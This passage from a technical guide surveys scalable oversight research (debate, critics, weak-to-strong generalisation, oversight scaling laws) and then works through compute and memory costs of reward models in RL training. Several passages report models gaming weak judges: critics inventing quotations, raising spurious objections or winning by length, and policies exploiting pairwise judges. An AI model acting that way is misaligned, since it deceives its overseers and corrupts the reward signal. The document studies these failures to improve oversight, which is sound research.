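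In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported the first strong result for debate, on a reading test. Models debated questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Weaker models acting as judges answered 76% of the questions correctly with debate and 48% without help, while human judges answered 88% and 60%. Much of this gain may come from the debaters quoting the hidden text, since the advantage shrinks when the judge can read it too.

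*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper led by Kenton, also tested judges that could see the whole problem, in areas such as maths and coding. Debate did better than consultancy but didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Beating consultancy is a low bar in such experiments because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

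Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap. Their proposer writes its own answer and argues for it. In a debate, a critic reads the answer, chooses whether to agree, and argues for its choice. The judge then marks the answer as right or wrong. The table shows how many points higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (proposer, judge) | Gain from debate |
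|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 |

The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. The two smallest differences are within the noise. In the three successful pairings, the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. The judge's macro-F1 then came within 3 points of the critic's. Gemini 3 Flash did this as a judge while solving only 13% of the puzzles alone, which is good evidence that a judge with help doesn't need to be able to produce the answers.

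In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and its presence made the judge less careful. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that included an independent check fell from 67–82% under consultancy to 16–31% under debate. This explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

Debate mainly improved the rejection of wrong answers, which is more useful for a reward than better acceptance of correct ones. In the successful pairings, it cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 points without a clear change in false rejections. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique would therefore have done almost as well with less compute.

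Very weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer for the judge to verify. This method beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. The comparison covers one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

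People and language models can also respond differently to the same debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate by Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life.

| Judge | Before | After |
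|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People improved a lot, but they ended only about 8 points above chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the improvement carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, is well within the noise. The results for language models are hard to interpret because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 could already answer most of the questions, and with more than 40 experiments on models, a few would show a gain or a loss by chance.

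### Training against a critic

None of these debate experiments trained a policy on the judge's verdicts, so no policy could learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues tested this kind of training by adding a critic to their maths runs. The same model writes a solution under one prompt and criticises it for the judge under another. The judge votes eight times. If six votes accept the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Both sets of outputs update the same weights.

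| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

At its peak, the critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and reference answers, though that is only 2 points. The critic helped more later in training. Accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. A developer without reference answers can't identify the best checkpoint, so a policy that stays accurate is more useful than one with a slightly higher peak.

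The critic had to learn alongside the solver, because in preliminary runs a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The critic also needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every exchange by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble about ambiguous wording in the problem as well as to find real gaps.

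Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with one critique. The reply had not helped the normal judge, which matches Elasky's results. Rebuttals may therefore be worthwhile only when the judge is very weak.

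When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster than in the run without a critic, so pairwise comparison is not a substitute for a critic.

Other recent results are less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters with a weaker judge on maths, and accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Their policy could already solve most of its problems before training, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used best-of-n as a stand-in for training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

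It is still uncertain whether the benefit extends beyond maths. In subjective tasks, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a persuasive one. Maths has its own difficulty. Kenton's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might have had to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong.

### How success changes with the capability gap

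Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees. Each model gets one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The overseer's chance of success depends on the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Engels and colleagues then relate each of these ratings to the model's general ability, g, as measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers. The general form of the fit has two plateaus joined by a straight line:

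- below a threshold g₁, the model can't do the task and its rating stays at a low level
- between g₁ and g₂, its rating rises by α points for each point of general ability
- above g₂, it has mastered the task and its rating stops rising

If α is 0.5, an overseer that gains 200 points of general ability gains 100 points at oversight, which raises a 50% chance of success to 64%.

In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern, and on a fourth, neither the judge's strength nor the debaters' made much difference. This is encouraging for debate, but it comes from only 20 questions per dataset.

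The paper also analyses a chain of overseers, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose α is 1 for both roles and the overseer leads by 800 points when the two models are equally capable. If the policy is 800 points stronger in general ability, overseeing it directly has a 50% chance of success. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each step has a 91% chance and the whole chain has an 83% chance. Four steps raise this to 88%, but many more would lower it, because each step adds another chance of failure. When the policy has the advantage at equal ability, a chain doesn't seem to help.

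Using the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best chain for debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the policy is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. A judge that picked sides at random would succeed 50% of the time, so the chain provides almost no oversight. The estimates for three other games, in which random play almost never wins, are between 9% and 14%. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

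These percentages are rough. The models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. The calculation also assumes that the steps fail independently, but related models make overlapping mistakes. Nobody trained a model in these games, so the curves can't show how quickly a policy would learn to exploit its judge.

### Learning more than the labels contain

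A stronger model might also learn the right behaviour from flawed labels, if it already understands the task better than its supervisor does. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested it at OpenAI with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
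2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or one half. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. Results from plain fine-tuning depended heavily on the task.

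| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% for some small gaps |
| Predicting preferences in ChatGPT's data | About 10%; almost never above 20% |

The last row matters most here because the student in that task is a reward model. With a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 80%, recovering 10% of the gap gives a reward model that is right 62% of the time. A developer therefore can't expect a strong reward model just from training a large network on a weak model's preferences.

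Students fall short partly because they learn to copy their supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the supervisor's labels perfectly would do no better than the supervisor. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first epoch. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, even though they had more capacity to do so.

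Burns and colleagues tried to discourage copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language benchmarks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap between supervisor and student. They also tried a chain of models in which each labels data for the next larger one. This helped on chess but not on reward modelling. They didn't train a policy against any of the resulting reward models.

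The same formula applies to Kenton's maths runs, with the judge's own 66.7% as the supervisor's score and the run with reference answers as the ceiling. At its peak, the policy recovered 56% of the gap with the judge alone and 76% with the critic. These figures are not comparable with the 10%, because Kenton's judge assessed solutions that the policy wrote, while Burns's supervisor had to supply the labels itself. Finding the peaks also requires an answer key.

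More recent work has mostly studied when weak labels can be trusted. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors for classification tasks. The bounds suggest that the supervisor should be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train for too long. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's hidden states which labels are correct, and keeps only those. The student then supervises the next model, and the paper reports that gains build up along the chain. Unlike Burns's chain, this one discards doubtful labels at each step.

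*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies the setting where Burns and colleagues had the least success. It trains scalar reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss on a weaker reward model's preferences, then tests them under preference shift, where the preferences differ from those in training. Its title suggests that a gain on preferences like those in training doesn't guarantee a gain on different ones. That is a serious limitation for a reward model, because the policy's answers change throughout the policy's training.

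### How artificial the weak supervisors are

Researchers can measure success only if they know the right answers, so each experiment has to make its supervisor weak in some artificial way.

| Experiment | Weaker supervisor | Why it is weaker | What the experiment tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People and smaller models | Can't see the text | Judging only |
| Engels and colleagues | Lower-rated chat models | Lower general ability | Judging only |
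| Elasky and colleagues | Smaller or older models | Solves fewer problems | Judging only |
| Carro and colleagues | People and weaker models | People lack expertise; models score lower on benchmarks | Judging only |
| Burns and colleagues | Small pretrained models | Much less pretraining compute | Fine-tuning on weak labels |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Smaller and less capable | Reinforcement learning |

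Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising a superhuman model could be harder than their experiments suggest. First, their student models were pretrained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, so they had already seen examples of the right behaviour. There might be no such examples for a superhuman model's best abilities. Second, a superhuman model would be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to copy human mistakes more easily than the students copied the mistakes of the small models that supervised them.

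Kenton's setup has a similar limitation, because its judge and policy have similar architectures and training data. It is closer to a plausible near-term use, in which a developer trains each new model with the previous generation as judge, but it provides less evidence about people supervising a system far more capable than they are.

### Training with a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues suggest two checks before relying on a critic, both of which a developer can run on problems with known answers. The critic should classify answers more accurately than the judge does alone, and the judge should test the critic's claims instead of repeating them. If either check fails, another critic or a better judge is likely to help more than extra rounds of argument.

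The developer should repeat these checks during training, because the policy and the critic both change. Some problems with known answers should be kept out of training for this purpose, as they should when a policy judges itself.

When a task has no answer key, the developer can temporarily use expert judgement in its place. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise with a model's help and experts check how close they come to expert judgement. If the assisted non-experts fall well short on problems the experts can still judge, the developer has little reason to trust the same method on problems the experts can't judge.

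## Calculating the compute and memory

Larger reward models, written reasoning, ensembles and critics all take extra compute. A developer can estimate most of it before renting hardware, using two rules of thumb. A language model with N parameters takes about 2N operations (single additions or multiplications) to read or write one token, and about 6N to train on it.

As *Inference Arithmetic* explains, each of the N weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N operations. Training uses the same 2N, plus 2N to carry the error signal back through the layers and 2N to calculate how each weight should change, for a total of 6N. MatX, a chip company, credits the 6N rule to Kaplan and colleagues (2020).

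The rules leave out attention, the part of the network that compares each token with the others. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, attention adds about 3% to the compute at 1,000 tokens and doubles it at about 30,000. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, so N is 3 billion for compute and 30 billion for memory.

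### The cost of one answer

Suppose a policy with 8 billion parameters writes answers of 1,000 tokens, and the prompts are short enough to ignore.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes the answer | 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| The reference model reads it | 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| The policy trains on it | 6 × 8 billion × 1,000 | 4.8 × 10¹³ |
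| Total | | 8.0 × 10¹³ |

Many training systems also run the policy over each answer again before the update, because the probabilities it computes during generation can differ slightly from those it computes during training. This extra pass would add another 1.6 × 10¹³. The next table excludes it and shows what different supervisors add to the total above.

| Supervisor | Tokens per answer | Operations | Share of the rest |
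|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B scalar | Reads 1,000 | 1.2 × 10¹² | 1.5% |
| 8B scalar | Reads 1,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 20% |
| 8B generative | Reads 1,000, writes 2,000 | 4.8 × 10¹³ | 60% |
| 70B scalar | Reads 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 175% |

Scoring with a scalar reward model of M parameters adds 2M/(10N), or M/(5N), to the rest of the compute for a policy of N parameters. A reward model as large as the policy therefore adds a fifth, and one five times as large takes as much compute as everything else. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model added less than 1% to the compute for its 175-billion-parameter policy. NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter reward model added about 180% for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

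The supervisor's compute depends as much on how many times it processes each answer as on its size. An 8-billion-parameter judge that compares all pairs of eight answers in both orders processes each answer 14 times, which raises its relative compute from 20% to 280%.

The formula also helps to decide when a larger reward model isn't worth the extra compute. Yu and colleagues chose a 4-billion-parameter verifier for their long-document training because they thought a larger one would take too much compute. With their 8-billion-parameter policy, a single reading by that verifier adds about 10% to the compute. A 32-billion-parameter verifier adds about 80%, and it improved the score by only 0.6 points.

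### Why time doesn't follow the operation count

A model uses the same number of operations to read a token as to write one, but writing takes much longer. The model can read all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, so it loads each weight from memory once and uses it for every token. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so it must reload all the weights for each one. According to imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?*, the measure to watch is the number of operations the chip performs per byte it loads.

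An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and load 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. At these peak speeds, an 8-billion-parameter model reads a 1,000-token answer in about 0.016 seconds. Writing the same answer takes 4.8 seconds, 300 times as long, because the GPU loads the model's 16 GB of weights once for each token.

Batching closes much of this gap. If the GPU generates 100 answers at once, each weight it loads serves 100 tokens, so the batch takes little longer than one answer. But each answer needs its own key-value cache, which stores what the attention layers computed for earlier tokens. In a model built like Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 0.13 GB per 1,000 tokens. When each of the 100 answers reaches 1,000 tokens, their caches take up 13 GB, and the GPU has to load almost twice as much data per token as it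 did at the start.

Long answers cause a further delay because the update usually has to wait for the slowest one. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts policy averaged about 3,700 tokens per answer, but a few answers reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the time.

Each stage's share of the measured time is therefore quite different from its share of the operations. In the budget above, generation is 20% of the policy's operations and the update is 60%. When Shen and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO, generation took 67% of each 53.7-second step and training took 16%. Generation takes a larger share when answers are long. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a code model and 91% for a maths model with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports only 70% at 16,000 tokens,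 so the share also depends on the task and the software.

A scalar reward model therefore usually takes a smaller share of the time than of the operations, since it only reads. A judge that writes can take a larger share. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), which trains policies with rubrics, each step took 40 seconds for generation, 60 for grading and 15 for the update. The developer can switch to a faster grader, or grade finished answers while the policy writes others:

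| Arrangement | Calculation | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader, after generation | 40 + 60 + 15 | 115 |
| Original grader, during generation | max(40, 60) + 15 | 75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as grader, after generation | 40 + 18 + 15 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as grader, during generation | max(40, 18) + 15 | 55 |

In the last row, the grader adds no time. *RRC* (2026) used the same method, running several generative reward models in parallel, and training took almost as long as in the baseline pipeline.

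If the policy is slow, even an elaborate reward model adds little to the total time. The verifier in *Dockerless* (2026) explores a code repository in several steps before it scores a coding agent's work. This takes up to 180 seconds, but the agent takes 2,308 seconds on average, so the verifier accounts for only 7.2% of the total.

Running the reward model in parallel with the policy shortens the policy's wait but doesn't remove the cost of the reward model's GPUs. In Shen and colleagues' run, the policy waited only 0.01 seconds per step for the reward and value models, but those two models occupied 4 of the 12 machines, each with eight H100s. A developer who pays by the GPU-hour should count those GPUs as well as the waiting time.

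For judges that write, spreading the model over more GPUs recovers some of the speed lost by using a larger model. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that a model's maximum writing speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. By that estimate, a 70-billion-parameter judge writes about a third as fast as an 8-billion-parameter one, although it performs almost nine times as many operations per token.

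### Counting memory

A frozen model usually takes 2 bytes per parameter. A model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter with Adam, the most common optimiser: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. If each of the four models in PPO has 8 billion parameters, they need the following memory:

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
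|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 128 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 16 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 16 GB |
| Value model | 16 | 128 GB |
| Total | | 288 GB |

The value model takes eight times as much memory as the reward model. A frozen reward model with 70 billion parameters would take 140 GB, slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter value model takes. A developer who can avoid training a value model could therefore fit a much larger reward model in the same memory.

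These totals are minimums. *NgramRL* (2026) describes GPU memory during such training as already filled by the policy, its gradients, the optimiser's data and the key-value caches. Training also has to store each layer's intermediate results, which take more memory as the answers get longer. But frozen weights don't have to stay on the GPU. Shen and colleagues kept the reference and reward models' weights in CPU memory and moved them to the GPU when needed.

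### What the value model costs

An 8-billion-parameter value model processes each answer and is then trained on it, which takes 8N operations per token, or 6.4 × 10¹³ per answer. That is 80% of the compute the policy itself uses and four times what a reward model of the same size uses for scoring. If the developer chooses a 70-billion-parameter reward model and copies it to make the value model, the copy alone uses seven times as much compute as the policy.

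Copying the reward model to initialise the value model is convenient because it already responds to the features that earn a high score. But *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) points out that a reward model learns to score only the last token of a finished answer. It tends to score earlier tokens too low because the answer looks incomplete. Early in an answer, a value model that starts from these weights therefore underestimates the reward still to come. PPO then gives early tokens too much credit, and the policy learns to write shorter answers, which is especially harmful for maths problems that need long reasoning.

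The paper's remedy is to train the value model before reinforcement learning begins. A fixed policy, such as the SFT model, writes answers, and the value model learns to predict the rewards they receive. Training continues until its predictions are accurate, and later runs can start from the saved checkpoint. *VAPO* (2025) uses the same procedure and reports that ordinary PPO caused answer lengths to collapse and performance to worsen on long reasoning tasks. If the policy and value model have 8 billion parameters each, this extra stage takes about 6.4 × 10¹³ operations per answer, 1.6 × 10¹³ to write it and 4.8 × 10¹³ to train the value model on it.

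The value model can also be much smaller than the policy. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on maths with two 1.7-billion-parameter value models. The value models learned from different answers to the same prompts, so they made different errors, and their average was more reliable than either alone. Compared with using a full-sized value model, this reduced peak memory by 20% and the time per step by about 20 seconds.

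At 16 bytes per parameter, replacing a 14-billion-parameter value model with two 1.7-billion-parameter ones saves 170 GB, or 38%, of the 448 GB needed for the trained models. The measured saving was smaller, presumably because caches and intermediate results still took up memory.

Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models. A single value model with 1.7 billion parameters could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one, for which 4 billion parameters were enough. Larger value models gave better policies, and they recommend using the largest that fits. Their full method also changed the policy's loss, so its lead of about 3 points over GRPO isn't due to the value models alone.

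GRPO and RLOO have no value model, so they don't need the extra memory and compute. In the 8-billion-parameter example, this cuts memory from 288 to 160 GB and operations per answer, including scoring, from 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 9.6 × 10¹³. The policy has to write several answers to each prompt, but the total number of answers can stay the same if each batch has fewer prompts. The developer loses the value model's estimate of which tokens contributed to the reward.

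### Adapters and shared networks

Using low-rank adapters for both the policy and the value model cuts the memory needed for the four 8-billion-parameter models from 288 GB to about 64 GB, plus a little for the adapters. This is consistent with *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), which reduced a PPO run from eight A100 GPUs to two.

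The saving can be smaller. In the reinforcement learning runs of Sidahmed and colleagues, adapters lowered peak memory by only 20% to 26% and made training 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. Adapters helped more when training the reward model itself, which involves no generation and no other models. Sidahmed and colleagues note that the savings depend on the hardware and the length of the examples.

With adapters, all four models can also share one network. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with two heads, one that predicts the next token and one that outputs a score. During PPO, they froze this network and added two sets of adapters:

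- with the first set switched on, the network is the policy
- with the second set switched on, it is the value model
- with both switched off, its two heads serve as the reference model and the reward model

| Arrangement | Memory for the models | Answers per batch on each GPU | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four networks, with adapters | 53.2 GB | 1 | 18.75 |
| One network, two sets of adapters | 15.9 GB | 4 | 6.47 |
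| One network, one set of adapters | 14.3 GB | 4 | 5.01 |

The first row is close to the rule's prediction for four frozen copies at 2 bytes per parameter. Santacroce and colleagues got the extra speed by using the freed memory for larger batches. The part of each step that includes generation took about 17 seconds for one answer and 20 seconds for four, as expected when loading the weights takes most of the time.

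Using one set of adapters for both the policy and value model saved a little more memory but produced a worse policy. GPT-4 preferred its answers 46.5% of the time on average, against 55.5% with two sets and 50.7% with four networks. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, four networks did better than either shared arrangement, perhaps because it is hard for a small network to learn both language and preferences. Sharing less, with one network for the policy and reference model and another for the reward and value models, saved about 20% of memory without making the policy worse.

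Sharing a network also means that the reward model has to be the same size as the policy and come from the same checkpoint, so the developer can't use a larger reward model or one that makes different errors. Losing those options may matter more than the memory saved. Sharing suits projects that couldn't otherwise run PPO.

### One-off and recurring costs

Training a reward model takes less compute than using it to train a policy. With 80,000 preference pairs and 500 tokens per answer, one epoch covers 80 million tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on them takes 6 × 8 billion × 80 million operations, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁸. If the policy then writes 500,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the policy itself takes 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, about ten times as many. The next table adds the compute for scoring those answers, with no value model.

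| Scalar reward model | Training it once | Scoring 500,000 answers | Total with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8B | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 70B | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |

Increasing the reward model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises the total by about a quarter, a modest increase given that larger reward models often train better policies. Going from 8 to 70 billion nearly triples the total. The table leaves out human labels, which can easily cost more than the compute for a small reward model.

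A developer who trains several policies trains the reward model once but has to generate and score responses in every run, including failed ones. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, and failed attempts raised this to 2,472. All the earlier training stages together took 327. Reward model training uses a larger share of the compute if the developer repeats it as the policy changes. Retraining the 8-billion-parameter model five times on 80,000 pairs would take 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, almost half the policy's own compute.

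The gap between training a reward model and using it can be much wider in GPU-hours than in operations, because generation uses the hardware less efficiently. For example, a PPO run with the larger POLAR model took almost 200 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning that model.

### A larger judge or a larger policy

A larger policy needs more compute every time someone uses it, while a larger judge needs more only during training. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge was rated almost the same as an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge. If each story has 1,000 tokens, the compute required is as follows.

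| | 4B policy, 14B judge | 8B policy, 4B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and reference model, two stories | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Judge, both orders | 1.12 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Total per prompt | 1.92 × 10¹⁴ | 1.92 × 10¹⁴ |
| Memory for weights and optimiser | 100 GB | 152 GB |
| Each 1,000-token story after training | 8 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

The two arrangements take the same number of operations per prompt, but the one with the larger reward model needs a third less memory. It should also train faster, because more of its operations process existing text and fewer generate new text. After training, its policy takes half as much compute to run.

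Training on about 22,000 pairs of 1,000-token stories, with each pair in both orders, takes 7.3 × 10¹⁸ operations for the larger judge and 2.1 × 10¹⁸ for the smaller one. The smaller policy uses 8 × 10¹² fewer operations per story, so it offsets the larger judge's extra training compute after about 650,000 stories. A public service could generate that many quickly, but a research project might never do so.

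The near-tie in ratings may not hold outside creative writing. For tasks that depend on knowledge or long reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter policy may have abilities that a 4-billion-parameter one can't learn from any judge. The developer can test this by training both arrangements briefly on the actual task, then comparing the policies with equal compute for serving, for example by letting the smaller policy write two answers and keeping the better answer.
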